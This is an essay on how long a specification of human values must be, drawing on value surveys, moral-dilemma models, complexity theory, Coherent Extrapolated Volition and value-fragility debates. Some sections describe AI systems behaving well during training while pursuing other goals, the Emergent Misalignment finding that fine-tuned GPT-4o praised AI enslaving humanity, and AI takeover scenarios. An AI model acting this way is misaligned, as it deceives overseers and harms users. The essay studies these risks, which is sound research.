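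When people choose the option they say would make them happier, that is weak evidence for hedonism, since someone who wants knowledge or friendship for its own sake will usually be happier with it than without it. Choosing an option they say would make them less happy is better evidence against hedonism, but errors in measuring happiness could produce the same pattern. Suppose that people choose purely by expected happiness, that its correlation with a sense of purpose is 0.6, and that their survey answers about happiness contain random error with a quarter of the variance of their true expected happiness. A standard regression would then give a weight of about 0.72 to stated happiness and 0.17 to purpose, even though nobody in the example wants purpose for its own sake.

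People may also misjudge what they would do. *What we say and what we do* describes an experiment in which participants could keep more money if another person received painful electric shocks. They kept more when the money and shocks were real than when the choice was hypothetical. Some of those who kept the money may have thought they were doing wrong, so the real choices do not necessarily reveal their true values.

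For *Beyond Happiness and Satisfaction* (2014), Benjamin, Heffetz, Kimball and Nichole Szembrot compiled 136 aspects of well-being from the work of philosophers, psychologists and economists. They had about 4,600 Americans choose between options that offered slightly more of some aspects and slightly less of others, and used these choices to estimate the weight of each aspect. Family, health, security, freedom, living by one's values, happiness and satisfaction with life all received high weights.

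No single aspect accounted for the choices, but the weights themselves take up little space. Seven binary digits are enough to record a weight on a scale with 128 steps, so all 136 weights would fit into

$$136 \times 7 = 952 \text{ binary digits},$$

or 119 bytes. Most of the length of the description would lie in explaining what the 136 aspects are. The weights also apply only to small changes, and someone who would give up a little freedom for a little more health might refuse to give up all of it for any amount.

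The researchers chose the 136 entries on the list, and many of them overlap, so 136 is not an estimate of how many terminal values people have. A respondent could also give health a high weight because illness is unpleasant, or security because it protects their family. Finding out whether respondents value health or security for its own sake would require offering each of them the pleasure without the health, or the family's safety without the security, as in Yudkowsky's test.

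### Values on a circle

Some people care much more about security than others do, and the psychologist Shalom Schwartz studied how such differences are related. In work published in 1992, he had people in 20 countries, mostly schoolteachers and students, rate 56 values as guiding principles in their lives, from −1 (opposed to their values) to 7 (of supreme importance).

Schwartz sorted the values into ten types: power, achievement, hedonism, stimulation, self-direction, universalism, benevolence, tradition, conformity and security. He used "universalism" to mean concern for all people and for nature, and "benevolence" to mean concern for people close to oneself. He arranged the types in a circle. People who rate one type highly tend to rate its neighbours highly too, and to give less importance to the types on the opposite side. For example, someone devoted to power usually cares about achievement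 too, but less about universalism.

In 2012, Schwartz and his colleagues divided the same circle into 19 types after surveying about 6,000 people in ten countries. They split security, for instance, into personal security and the security of society. The circle kept its shape, so the number of types depends partly on how finely a researcher divides it. Neither ten nor 19 is therefore a count of the things people ultimately want.

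Two axes account for much of the pattern. One runs from openness to change to a preference for order and tradition, and the other from self-interest to concern for others. In simplified form, the rating that person $i$ gives to value $j$ is

$$x_{ij} = m_j + a_j p_i + b_j q_i + e_{ij},$$

where $m_j$ is the average rating of that value, $p_i$ and $q_i$ are the person's positions on the two axes, $a_j$ and $b_j$ record how strongly the rating depends on each position, and $e_{ij}$ is whatever is left over.

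Two numbers per person may therefore be enough to predict roughly how that person's ratings differ from the average. This shortens the description of how people differ, but not the description of the values themselves. A reader would still need the other three numbers for each of the 56 values, and an explanation of what each value is.

Anything that everyone values equally has no effect on the axes. If all the teachers and students had given their children's health a 7, both $a_j$ and $b_j$ would have been zero for that item. An analyst looking only at differences between people would never have discovered that they cared about it.

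The ratings do not separate ends from means either. Schwartz phrased 30 of the 56 items as ends and the rest as ways of behaving, but the supposed ends include wealth, which most people presumably want for what it can buy. His results are good evidence that people in many countries face similar conflicts between similar values, but much weaker evidence about which of these values are terminal.

### Predicting judgements about life and death

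The Moral Machine website collected roughly forty million decisions from people in over two hundred countries about what a self-driving car should do when it could not avoid killing someone. *Scaling up Psychology via Scientific Regret Minimization* (Agrawal, Peterson and Griffiths, 2019) used about 15 million of these decisions, in which an empty car had to hit one of two groups of pedestrians. The groups contained up to 20 kinds of character, including girls, old women, female doctors, criminals and dogs.

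Their basic model gives each group the value

$$v = \sum_i u_i n_i + \sum_m \lambda_m f_m,$$

where $n_i$ is the number of characters of kind $i$ and $u_i$ is the weight of one such character. The second sum covers two moral principles, with $f_m$ equal to 1 if a principle applies and 0 if not. One penalises a group if saving it requires the car to swerve, and the other penalises a group that is crossing illegally. The probability that a participant saves the group on the left is

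$$P(\text{left}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(v_{\text{left}} - v_{\text{right}})}}.$$

If the groups have equal value, the probability is 50 per cent, and if the left group is worth one unit more, it rises to 73 per cent. The researchers fitted the weights to most of the decisions and tested the models on the rest. They also trained a neural network, a program with more than 3,000 adjustable numbers that can learn almost any pattern from enough data.

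| Model | Decisions predicted correctly |
|---|---|
| Two principles only | 63.0% |
| Weights for 20 characters only | 71.9% |
| Characters and principles together (22 numbers) | 75.6% |
| The same model with further rules added | 76.8% |
| Neural network | 76.8% |

To find the further rules, the researchers looked at where the 22-number model disagreed with the neural network. Researchers usually look for a model's largest errors against the data, but in a very large data set many of these are accidents. In one dilemma, 99.4 per cent of 649 participants apparently chose to kill four people to save a dog and three cats, while in 44 similar dilemmas between 11 and 26 per cent did. The odd result was noise, and it had little effect on the neural network's predictions because the network had learned from all the similar cases.

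The disagreements with the network were more useful. The 22-number model often predicted that people would kill someone crossing illegally if saving that person meant swerving into an animal, because the penalties for crossing illegally and for swerving added up to more than the difference in weight between the human and the animal. Most people actually saved the human. Agrawal and colleagues added a rule favouring humans over animals, and then had to exempt criminals from it. In a new survey, when the alternative was a dog, participants saved criminals from the car 11 to 28 percentage points less often than they saved other people.

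Another exception was that participants penalised a group less for crossing illegally if it contained only children than if it also included an adult, presumably because they did not hold children responsible. Particularists would expect such exceptions to exceptions, but the researchers could state them as rules, and the longer model did as well as the network.

How much did the basic model already capture? A table listing the majority's answer to every dilemma would have matched 80.4 per cent of the decisions, and the rest is disagreement among the participants. Guessing gets 50 per cent right. The 22-number model therefore achieved

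$$\frac{75.6 - 50}{80.4 - 50} \approx 84\%$$

of the possible improvement over guessing. The true share is probably a little higher, because the researchers did not test the table on new decisions. At eight binary digits each, the 22 numbers take up 22 bytes.

The result shows that people's judgements about a narrow kind of case can follow quite a short rule once somebody has chosen the relevant features. It doesn't show that human morality fits into 22 bytes, because the website's designers had already reduced each situation to 20 kinds of character, a traffic signal and the position of a car, and anyone using the model must be able to recognise a doctor or a child. Friendship, freedom, beauty and promises don't appear in the dilemmas, so no model of the answers could include them.

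The weights also describe participants' choices but not their motives. Someone may spare a doctor because doctors save other people, or because they think doctors deserve more respect. The same $u_i$ fits both motives, though the first would make part of the doctor's weight instrumental. Participants also tended to save athletes rather than large people, and many might be as embarrassed to see that written down as Bob was by his prison sentences.

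## Whether a short instruction can point to values too long to write out

The 22 numbers that summarise people's decisions about self-driving cars are useful only to a reader who can already recognise a doctor or a child. Indirect specification relies on the reader for much more, because it gives only a pointer to the people who hold the values and an instruction for working out what they want. Similarly, "the text of the novel on my desk" is a complete description for anyone in the room, however long the novel is.

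Conditional complexity, the length of the shortest program that outputs one thing when given another, makes this exact. If $v$ is a full specification of human values and $h$ is a full record of the people who hold them, then, apart from a small overhead,

$$K(v) \le K(h) + K(v \mid h).$$

$K(h)$ is enormous because $h$ covers billions of brains. $K(v)$ could therefore be far too large for anyone to write $v$ out, even if $K(v \mid h)$, the length of the instruction, were only a few lines. Yudkowsky's thesis allows for this, since he denies only that there is a simple "non-meta" solution. How long the instruction has to be is a separate and difficult question.

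Yudkowsky's program that reruns evolution until something like humanity appears does not even need anyone to supply the people. On Arbital he suggests that it might be a Turing machine with 100 states. A Turing machine is an idealised computer that reads and writes symbols on a tape by following a fixed table. With two symbols, the table for 100 states has 200 entries. Each entry takes one binary digit for the symbol to write, one for the direction to move and seven for the next state, so the whole table takes

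$$200 \times 9 = 1{,}800 \text{ binary digits},$$

or 225 bytes. That is less than a quarter of his imaginary thousand-byte specification. Charging for running time would hardly change this. One measure, devised by the computer scientist Leonid Levin, adds the base-2 logarithm of the number of steps to a program's length, so a run of $10^{50}$ steps would add only 166 digits.

The program would still have to identify the right species. If it numbered the hundred billion species it created, 37 binary digits could pick one out, but nobody could know which number to write without running the search. The program would then have to work out what that species valued, which would require the same instruction that a reader who can consult living people would need. The program suggests that a short description might exist, but it doesn't solve the difficult part of indirect specification.

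### What people would want if they knew more

Yudkowsky's *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004) makes the best-known proposal for such an instruction. A very powerful AI would do what humanity would want "if we knew more, thought faster", and had become more like the people we wish we were. It would act only where people's wishes, worked out this way, agreed.

Yudkowsky explains volition with a man called Fred, who has to choose between two boxes and wants the one with a diamond in it. Fred guesses that the diamond is in box A and asks for that box, but the diamond is in box B. In one sense he wants box B, because he would ask for it if he knew where the diamond was. Yudkowsky calls this Fred's volition. To find it, an AI would need a procedure that takes a description of Fred's mind, adds facts Fred does not know, and works out what he would then choose. Yudkowsky points out that calling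 a procedure's result "Fred's volition" does not guarantee that it is, since someone could imagine Fred replaced by a potted plant, interpret the waving of its leaves, and give that result the same name.

Other parts of the proposal correct for more than ignorance. Suppose Fred has decided to kill Steve and says it is because Steve hurts people, but he actually hates Steve, and he also believes that hatred never justifies killing. If he hated Steve less, he would be horrified by the plan, so Yudkowsky would not count the killing as part of Fred's volition. The procedure must also model how people influence one another, since nobody grows up in isolation. It must also work out which of his desires Fred would want counted, so it depends partly on its own results.

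Yudkowsky introduces three measures of how far to trust the outcome. Spread is how unpredictable a person's volition is, muddle is how much it contradicts itself, and distance is how hard it would be to explain that volition to the person as they are now. Agreement between people counts for more when they feel strongly and are not muddled, so a firm preference held by 10 per cent of humanity might outweigh a weak one held by 60 per cent. Yudkowsky gives no formula for this weighing and calls the measures ad hoc.

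He also wanted the AI to prevent things more readily than it brought them about. If there were an 80 per cent chance that people's distant future selves would greatly value cheesecake, for reasons nobody today could understand, the AI should not fill people's lives with cheesecake, but it might stop them from destroying the cheesecakes they have. If people's wishes proved too chaotic to work out, the project should fail visibly and safely.

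One attraction of the proposal is that it does not preserve the mistakes of the people instructing the AI. According to Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, if the ancient Greeks had built a powerful AI and given it their own values, they would have told it to arrange glorious deaths in battle. An instruction to find out what they would want if they learned more might have had a better result. Such an instruction could also be easier to agree on. Two scientists who disagree about the mass of the electron can agree to settle it by experiment, and people with different moral views might similarly accept a procedure before they know what it will recommend.

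### What the proposal leaves open

The procedure must specify whose wishes count. Yudkowsky, writing on Arbital, chooses all living humans. He considers adding other mammals, the dead, or every thinking creature in the universe, but answers that living people could extend concern to any of these if they would want to on reflection. His reasons are partly political. Living people can object to being left out, and "everyone alive" is an obvious place to draw the line.

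One commenter denied that it is obvious whose values should count, or how much. A rich person might want weight to depend on people's present influence, a traditionalist might want to include everyone who has ever lived, and a parent of many children might want to count future generations. Giving everyone an equal share would also greatly reduce the influence of the researchers, investors and officials whose cooperation the project needs. The commenter did not think any of these options was natural enough to end the argument.

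The rule for combining people's wishes can matter as much as whose wishes they are. Bostrom has suggested an imaginary parliament in which delegates bargain, with a randomly chosen delegate becoming dictator if the bargaining fails. Thomas Cederborg noticed a dangerous flaw in this. Suppose that 1 per cent of people truly want to create a hell for everyone else, and that it would be 100 times as bad as a good future would be good. If the bargaining failed, everyone else could expect

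$$0.99 \times 1 + 0.01 \times (-100) = -0.01.$$

That is worse than an empty future, which counts as 0. The 1 per cent could therefore demand all the world's resources in return for not doing harm, and the others would have reason to accept. Yudkowsky agreed in 2023 that this rules out the random dictator. He added that anyone who could not reliably spot such a problem, perhaps including himself, was unfit to carry out the proposal.

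Most people, even after reflection, might be happy to own artificial people as slaves. To guard against such outcomes, Yudkowsky suggests also working out the volition of the project's contributors and using it to approve or reject what everyone's volition recommends. If the result is rejected, the AI works out everyone's volition again, leaving out the parts of people that would ignore others' interests if they had unchecked power. A second rejection shuts the AI down. These safeguards may be sensible, but they make the instruction longer, and someone has to say what counts as ignoring another person's interests.

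Yudkowsky does not expect people to agree about everything, and he would leave pizza toppings to individual choice. But if a procedure implied that people did not agree even about wanting to survive, he would conclude that somebody had defined volition badly and should try again. That is reasonable, though it means people would be using their existing moral judgements to help choose the procedure. Picking one procedure out of a dozen lengthens the description by only three or four bits. Yudkowsky warns that the procedure that finally passed would probably be the first one whose remaining faults nobody could see.

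He also concedes that even phrases such as "know more" and "extrapolate a human" seem complicated and depend on values. He thinks an AI would have to learn what people mean by their instructions before anyone could ask it to carry out this one. The proposal is therefore short for a reader who has access to the people and an excellent understanding of human speech. A reader that had only a record of atoms moving in human brains would need much more explanation. Another Arbital article, from 2017, calls it plausible that a rule for learning values is much shorter than the values themselves, but reports that critics had immediately rejected every formal proposal.

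### Four explanations of the same behaviour

An obvious way to make the instruction precise is to infer what people want from what they do. Mindermann and Armstrong (2018), in *Occam’s razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, studied whether this could work for people who make mistakes. They describe a person by a reward function $R$, which scores each action in each situation, and a planner $p$, which turns those scores into behaviour. The planner includes all the person's skill, bias and weakness of will. If $\pi$ is everything the person would do in every possible situation, then

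$$p(R) = \pi.$$

The observer can see only $\pi$, and has to work out both $p$ and $R$ from it.

A simpler example is Nora, who takes an umbrella when it rains, leaves it at home when it is dry, and bets $20 every payday. Her friends think she wants to stay dry and keep her money but has a weakness for gambling. At least three other explanations fit her behaviour equally well.

| Explanation | Score for what Nora does | Score for the alternative | How she chooses |
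|---|---|---|---|
| Perfectly rational | 1 | 0 | Takes the highest score |
| Perfectly perverse | −1 | 0 | Takes the lowest score |
| No goals | 0 | 0 | Follows a fixed list of actions |
| Her friends' view | 1 for the umbrella decisions, −1 for betting | 0 | Takes the highest score, except on payday |

On the first view, Nora wants exactly what she gets, including the bets, so a machine that set out to help her would place her bets. On the second, she wants the opposite of what she gets and fails every time, so the machine would hide her umbrella when it rained and stop her betting. On the third, she has no goals and would do the same things whatever the scores were, so the machine would have nothing to do. Only her friends' view would lead the machine to keep her dry and away from the betting shop.

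Watching Nora for longer would not help. If she moved to a town without a betting shop and started buying lottery tickets, her behavior would fit both a rational Nora who wants lottery tickets and a perverse Nora who hates them. Mindermann and Armstrong assume that the observer already knows what the person would do in every situation, so more observation would add no information. They also apply an earlier theorem about agents that do not know which rewards they should pursue. Whatever such an agent does, its loss is at least half the largest possible loss under some possible reward function.

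Occam's razor would have the observer choose the simplest explanation. Unfortunately, the three strange explanations are about as short as an explanation can be. Any planner and reward that together produce Nora's behaviour are enough to reconstruct that behaviour, so no matching pair can be much shorter than the behaviour itself:

$$K(p, R) \ge K(\pi) - c,$$

where $c$ is the length of a short piece of code that runs the planner on the reward. But a planner $p_\pi$ that ignores the reward and just follows $\pi$ needs hardly anything more than $\pi$. Paired with a reward that is always 0, it has a length of

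$$K(p_\pi, 0) \le K(\pi) + c',$$

where $c'$ is another small constant. Nothing that fits can be much shorter than the explanation on which Nora has no goals. The rational and perverse versions also need only $\pi$ and a few lines of code.

The same argument applies to her friends' view. Anyone who has written it as a program can put a minus sign in front of every score and have the planner cancel them. The new program is only slightly longer and predicts the same behaviour, but it describes a woman who wants to be soaked and to lose money. So preferring short explanations is not a reliable way to tell what somebody wants from its opposite.

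These results assume a programming language in which such small changes take little code. That assumption is reasonable for ordinary languages, but someone could invent a language in which the true explanation was one digit long and all the others were enormous.

### How much the observer has to add

Mindermann and Armstrong also conjecture that any reasonable account of a person is considerably longer than the strange ones. They point out that a reasonable account has to measure each bias precisely. In one experiment, thinking about the last digits of their social security numbers changed how much people would pay for goods, and changed it more for chocolate than for wine. Judgements about what is rational also differ between cultures, and people sometimes revise them after hearing an argument. Finally, philosophers and economists have long looked for a simple way to infer preferences from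 behaviour and have not found one.

A critic objected that the same reasoning would stop physicists from discovering the laws of nature. Physicists explain events by combining laws with starting conditions, but somebody could always propose instead that the universe began empty, with a single "law" that lists everything that has ever happened. Yet physicists seem to have done well by looking for simple laws. The critic added that a very long account of a person can still be the shortest one that generates their behaviour, because human behaviour is also complicated.

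This is a good objection to the conjecture. The reply was that a reasonable account of a person contains information that the behaviour lacks. It has to classify paying more because of a social security number as a mistake and paying more for better chocolate as a preference, although the person pays more in both cases. But even if the reasonable account turned out to be the shortest, the version with the minus signs would be only a few digits longer, so the proven part of the result is enough to make simplicity an unsafe guide.

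The missing information may still be short. Suppose that a billion pairs of planner and reward fit a person's behaviour, all about equally short. Thirty binary digits would be enough to identify the right one. A couple of digits would rule out the three strange explanations of Nora, although others nearly as strange would take their place. The observer still needs a way of knowing which digits to write.

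Mindermann and Armstrong call the missing ingredient normative assumptions. One example might be that people who regret an action have usually made a mistake. People must share many such assumptions, because Nora's friends would mostly agree about her umbrella and her gambling without having studied either. Telling the machine to judge as her friends would is a short instruction, but it is another indirect specification, and people's judgements of their own attitudes can change with something as trivial as the order of the questions.

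Looking inside Nora's brain might help, since two people could behave alike for different reasons. Neuroscientists might find, for instance, that one system produces her bets and another produces the regret that follows. But a brain may not have separate parts for storing goals and for planning. Somebody would still have to decide which parts a helper should serve and which it should correct, because nothing in Nora's neurons marks that difference.

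### Asking a language model

A language model is a program that learns to predict text by training on an enormous amount of human writing. That writing includes many remarks about what people want, regret and forgive, so the model may already have learned many of the assumptions that Nora's friends use to understand her.

Barnett (2023), in *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument*, argued that GPT-4 should change people's minds about how hard it is to specify values. The model, which OpenAI released that year, gave reasonable answers to ethical questions and usually did what users meant rather than what they literally said. Barnett expected that programmers would soon be able to ask such a model whether an outcome was good and get answers about as reliable as an ordinary person's. They would then have a working function for judging outcomes without writing one by hand.

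Barnett argued that Yudkowsky and his colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) had thought it hard both to write down a function that captures human values and to get an AI to pursue it, and that the first now looked easier than they had suggested. He did not claim that GPT-4 cared about human values, or that MIRI researchers had expected AI systems never to understand them.

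Yudkowsky replied that he had never thought it would be hard for a highly intelligent machine to predict what people would approve of. He thought the complexity of values mattered because all the detail had to get into the machine's goals, and adding it to the machine's knowledge would not put it there. His paperclip maker could predict people's pain without caring about it.

Another MIRI researcher explained why knowledge might be easier to instil than values. Training can correct a system's false beliefs about people because they lead to failed predictions, but a system that understands people and wants something else may predict just as well. A critic correctly answered that trainers can also penalise bad conduct. But a system with other goals might behave well during training because it expects to gain by it, leaving no bad conduct to penalise.

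One participant summarized Barnett's position as the claim that a very short message, a line of code that asks GPT what is good, now points to roughly human values. Barnett accepted this as a reasonable summary. An opponent replied that "dial a random phone number and ask the person who answers" is also short and has never solved the problem. Others called the analogy unfair because a stranger on the phone would be slow and know nothing about the decision, whereas a language model could be part of the system and have access to the same information.

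The telephone call is a good example of indirect specification, and it suggests that MIRI's researchers and Barnett largely agree that an instruction to consult somebody can be very short if the person or model already exists. They disagree about whether anyone can build a system that reliably acts on the answers.

According to a further comment in the same discussion, what matters is $K(g \mid w)$, the length of the shortest description of the goal $g$ given $w$, everything the system already knows about the world. For a system that knows a great deal about people, "do what is good for them", "do what they will praise" and "do what gets a high score" may all be short goals. Training might produce any of the three if they led to the same behaviour during that period, and the behaviour would not show which one the system had learned. Nora's friends had much the same problem with her behaviour.

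GPT-4's good answers are also little evidence of how long a full description of values would be. A language model can learn many complicated things, so its success does not imply that values are simple. An open model with 14 billion parameters, stored at 16 bits each, takes up 28 gigabytes, about 36 times the upper limit that the genome sets on the information in inherited motives. The model's size is also only an upper limit, and most of the file must concern things other than values. The model does show that a finite file can hold something close to ordinary moral judgement, but defenders of incompressibility had never denied this.

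People in the debate also meant different things by "human values". Barnett compared the model with an average person's present judgements. Coherent extrapolated volition refers to what people would want after learning and thinking far more, and a model that predicts today's answers very well could fail to predict that.

Carlsmith, in an essay written shortly before he joined the AI company Anthropic, argued that knowing and caring may be less separate in language models than MIRI's researchers suppose. Human ancestors had no concept of reproductive success that natural selection could turn into a motive, but language models learn what "honesty" and "helpfulness" mean early in training, before developers try to shape their behaviour. Carlsmith thinks this makes such concepts more likely to help form the models' motives, though he agrees that a system can have a concept without being moved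 by it. He also notes that fairly basic training has produced good behaviour that carries over, imperfectly, to new situations.

This is some evidence that a short instruction can do more with a language model than with a machine that starts from nothing. But Carlsmith also finds it quite plausible that the motives of present systems would look very strange if people understood them. A system with strange motives could still give good answers in familiar cases, as Nora's four explanations show.

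### One direction for bad behaviour

In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Jan Betley and colleagues reported a more surprising example of behaviour carrying over. They further trained OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which an assistant wrote code with hidden security flaws without warning the user. The examples contained nothing about morality. Afterwards the model sometimes claimed that AI should enslave humanity, praised tyrants, or gave users dangerous advice. It gave such answers about 20 per cent of the time on a set of selected questions, while the original model gave none.

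Training on secure code did not have this effect. Neither did training on the same flawed code when the user had requested it for teaching a computer security class, so the flaws alone cannot explain the result. The model seems to have responded to the implication in the original examples that the assistant was harming people without telling them.

Follow-up studies that year looked for the cause inside the networks. At each step, a language model represents what it is processing as a long list of numbers, and a direction is a pattern of increases and decreases across that list. Anna Soligo, Edward Turner and colleagues trained an open model with 14 billion parameters on bad medical advice and found a direction that distinguished its harmful answers from its harmless ones. Removing that direction greatly reduced harmful answers, even in versions of the model trained on other kinds of bad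 advice. Researchers at OpenAI found a few similar patterns in their own models. The most important one also became active on quotations from morally dubious characters.

This looks like compression, because a small internal change affected sabotaged code, dangerous medical advice and admiration for tyrants, which have little in common on the surface. If values were unrelated facts, training a model to violate one should not affect the others. The experiments suggest that these networks represent many kinds of bad conduct partly through something those kinds share.

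But the description is short only for a reader that already has the network. The internal lists in that open model contain 5,120 numbers, so at 16 binary digits each a direction takes

$$5{,}120 \times 16 = 81{,}920 \text{ binary digits},$$

or about 10 kilobytes. The network takes nearly three million times as much. A direction copied into a different network would usually mean nothing, just as "page 50, line 3" means nothing to someone with the wrong book. All the knowledge of what makes medical advice dangerous or code insecure remains in the network.

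The network also learned from human writing, in which villains tend to have several vices at once, so it may have picked up a stock character rather than a principle behind morality. And a pattern that makes conduct worse in general does not settle what to do when honesty conflicts with kindness, or how to trade freedom against happiness. People often disagree about those questions even when they agree about who is a villain.

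### One sentence or twenty thousand words

AI developers have a practical interest in how short an instruction can be. In constitutional AI, a language model judges possible answers against written principles, and developers use its judgments as feedback in training. In *Specific versus General Principles for Constitutional AI* (2023), Sandipan Kundu and colleagues at Anthropic tested this method with a single principle, stated roughly as "do what's best for humanity", a phrase of 27 bytes.

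The single-sentence principle worked better than someone who believes values are complex might have expected. The largest models trained this way were harmless in conversation and expressed no interest in gaining power, although the principle does not mention power. Longer lists of principles still gave finer control over particular kinds of harm, so the single sentence replaced only part of the list. The test also covered only what models said in conversation, not what they might do with real power.

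Anthropic has since moved towards more explanation. The constitution it published for its Claude models in January 2026 has more than 20,000 words and replaced a much shorter list of separate principles. Most of it describes character and gives reasons, and only a few rules are absolute. Anthropic argues that training a model on a narrow rule can have unwanted effects elsewhere. For example, a model trained to always recommend professional help when somebody is upset, even when this doesn't help the person, might learn that it cares more about protecting itself than about the people it talks to. Betley and colleagues' experiment makes that worry more plausible.

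Anthropic's new constitution is weak evidence that one sentence is not enough, even for a model trained on a vast amount of human writing. Anthropic wrote a long document when a sentence would have been far easier, but publishing a long document doesn't test it against a short one. Some of the length also comes from matters that no account of human values would include, such as how a model should treat the businesses that pay to use it.

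## How much is lost when a description is shortened

Neither a single sentence nor a 20,000-word constitution reproduces human values exactly. Kolmogorov complexity concerns exact reproduction, but someone who wants good results might accept a description that keeps most of the value, which could be far shorter than an exact one.

A program that reproduces all ten thousand coin tosses from the earlier example needs about 10,000 binary digits. One that gets 9,000 of them right needs only about 5,300, because its writer can choose which tosses to get wrong. Roughly $2^{4700}$ sequences differ from any given one in at most 1,000 places, so about $2^{5300}$ well-chosen sequences are enough for each of the $2^{10000}$ possible sequences to be that close to at least one of them. A program that prints only 1s gets about half the tosses right and needs very few digits.

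Whether getting 90 per cent of the digits right is good enough depends on what they are for. On a true-or-false exam, 9,000 correct answers out of 10,000 earn a mark of 90 per cent, but a safe with a 10,000-digit combination opens only if every digit is correct.

The same idea applies to values. Let $V(p)$ be how good the future would be, by the full standard, if an agent followed the description $p$, and let $V_{\max}$ be how good it would be if the agent followed the full standard itself. The shortest description that secures a share $q$ of the available value has length

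$$L(q) = \min\{\,\ell(p) : V(p) \ge q\,V_{\max}\,\}.$$

An exact specification might fill a library while $L(0.9)$ fits on a page. Anyone who thinks no short description will do has to show that $L(q)$ stays long even when $q$ is small, which would make values more like the combination than the exam. The answer also depends on the agent, since $V(p)$ is the result of that agent acting on the description.

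### A future that keeps every value but one

In *Value is Fragile* (2009), Yudkowsky argued that any future not shaped by goals that reliably inherit the details of human morality would contain "almost nothing of worth". Each of his three examples leaves out one value and keeps nearly all the others.

One example leaves out boredom, so the mind in charge finds the best experience it can and replays it until the end of time. In another, the mind wants the feelings that people enjoy but doesn't care whether they correspond to anything real. It feels that it has made a great discovery, found the perfect lover or helped a friend, but it has done none of these things. The last example leaves out the value of conscious experience, so a machine makes real discoveries but nobody is there to enjoy them. Yudkowsky said he did not know whether such a machine was possible. He also said that more than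 one omission would do this much damage, but not every omission would.

Yudkowsky expected the future to be dull without human values to guide it. He was not objecting to strangeness; if things went well, he expected a galaxy full of beings whose pleasures and life stories he could never understand. One reader asked how an agent that had mastered nuclear fusion and could take planets apart could be dull. By Yudkowsky's standard, the engineering would have very little value if it produced only paperclips and nobody was there to admire it.

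Not everyone will accept his verdicts. Some of Carlsmith's friends would approve of a universe that repeated the best experience forever, or of one in which everyone lived in an experience machine. In Weijers's survey, the students who advised a stranger about the machine split almost evenly. The example of a future without consciousness is much more convincing, because it is hard to say who such a future would be good for.

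Even if all three verdicts are right, they do not show that a good description must be long. Three more lines could repair the three futures, one requiring variety, one requiring real friends and discoveries, and one requiring that somebody be conscious. A short description would still fail if there were hundreds of such requirements, or if each took hundreds of pages to define. Yudkowsky relies partly on the second possibility, because he thinks short English terms such as "learning" and "freely choosing" hide a great deal of detail.

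### Averages and products

Suppose that a good future has ten components, and that $g_i$ is the degree to which it satisfies component $i$, from 0 to 1. Two simple ways of combining them are

$$V_{\text{average}} = \frac{1}{10}\sum_{i=1}^{10} g_i \qquad\text{and}\qquad V_{\text{product}} = \prod_{i=1}^{10} g_i.$$

| The ten components | Average | Product |
|---|---|---|
| All at 99 per cent | 0.99 | 0.90 |
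| All at 90 per cent | 0.90 | 0.35 |
| Nine full, one at half | 0.95 | 0.50 |
| Nine full, one at zero | 0.90 | 0 |

The last future is 90 per cent of the way to perfection if we average the ten components, but worthless if we multiply them. Two people could therefore disagree about its value even if they agreed on every fact about it and on the list of components. The dispute about fragility is partly about how goods combine, and counting strings and programs cannot settle it.

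Neither rule seems right for everything. A world without consciousness may well be worth nothing, but a world without jokes would still be worth a lot. A mixed rule could multiply consciousness by the average of the other nine components. Removing consciousness would then remove all the value, while removing one of the others would remove about 11 per cent. If values work like that, a short description could keep most of the value as long as it got the few multipliers right.

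### Omissions and approximations

In *But exactly how complex and fragile?* (2019), the researcher Katja Grace was not convinced by the usual examples, in which a person writes down a list of values and forgets something important. She compared this to describing a face and forgetting to mention nostrils. A program that learns from many pictures of faces also makes mistakes, but they are different ones, and most of what it produces looks very much like a face. Grace expected a learned model of human flourishing to be similarly close. She could even imagine a written description coming close if a hundred people spent a hundred years on it, instead of one writer spending an hour.

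Her distinction matters even if goods multiply. Suppose that ten goods compete for the same resources, that the value of the future is the product of the amounts, and that the best policy gives each good a tenth. A learned approximation gets every weight wrong by a fifth, so it gives 12 per cent of the resources to five of the goods and 8 per cent to the other five. Compared with the best policy, the result is worth

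$$1.2^5 \times 0.8^5 \approx 0.82.$$

Every weight is wrong, but 82 per cent of the value remains. If the description had left out one good, the agent would have had no reason to spend anything on it, and the product would have been zero.

After Grace wrote, language models learned to give ordinary moral judgements about familiar cases, which fits her prediction quite well. Nate Soares, however, thought that her comparison with faces tested the wrong thing. He wanted to know whether the image a model rated most face-like would look human. When researchers adjust an image only to excite part of a recognition network as strongly as possible, they tend to get noise and meaningless patterns. Defenders of the comparison replied that face generators produce typical faces and don't search for the highest possible score. Grace's point, they said, was that a learned model does not leave out the nose.

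The two sides describe different uses of a model. Suppose a learned model scores a million plans for the future and is accurate about nearly all of them, but gives its ten highest scores to worthless plans. An agent that picks at random from the 10,000 highest-scoring plans has a 1 in 1,000 chance of choosing a worthless one, while an agent that picks the highest-scoring plan is certain to choose one. Both agents use the same model, so its accuracy on typical plans isn't enough to predict how good the chosen plan will be.

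Nobody knows how often a real model would rank its worst mistakes highest. A participant in the discussion of Grace's essay suggested that extreme failures might be rare unless an adversary searched for them. Another argued that nobody has defined how to measure the distance between two descriptions of value. Two descriptions that seem close to a person may be far apart in a machine's representation of the world, and vice versa. The claim that small errors are disastrous therefore means little without a definition of which errors are small.

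Grace also questioned the assumption that an AI would take over the world suddenly and keep its first set of values forever. If AI systems instead gradually became a larger part of the economy and government, people could keep correcting them. The outcome would depend on whether the corrections kept pace with the systems' growing influence. She noted that laws and social pressure already partly restrain corporations and political processes that don't share most people's values.

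That is a reasonable comparison, though existing corporations cannot overpower everybody else combined. Wei Dai, replying to Grace, worried instead that the arrival of very capable AI might be the last good opportunity to correct humanity's mistakes, and that any that remained afterwards would be permanent.

### How hard the agent has to push

Soares's reply relies on a version of Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure stops being reliable once people aim at it. Carlsmith describes how one version, extremal Goodhart, would apply to values. A slightly wrong standard may agree with the true one in the limited range of situations where anyone has compared them. A very powerful agent searches a much larger range, where the two may disagree. The future that scores highest by the wrong standard may then be no better, by the true one, than a future picked at random, and most random arrangements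 of matter contain nothing of interest to anyone.

Carlsmith doesn't regard this as a proof, since someone still has to explain when and why the agreement would break down. He also separates several claims that are easy to confuse. One, which he calls value fragility, is that if two agents' considered values differ slightly, a future optimised very hard by one will be worth little to the other. Another is that people with slightly different psychologies would end up with different values after reflection. This second claim doesn't depend on how hard anyone optimises, and Carlsmith's best guess is that it is false. If both claims were true, nearly everyone would find nearly everyone else's ideal future close to worthless.

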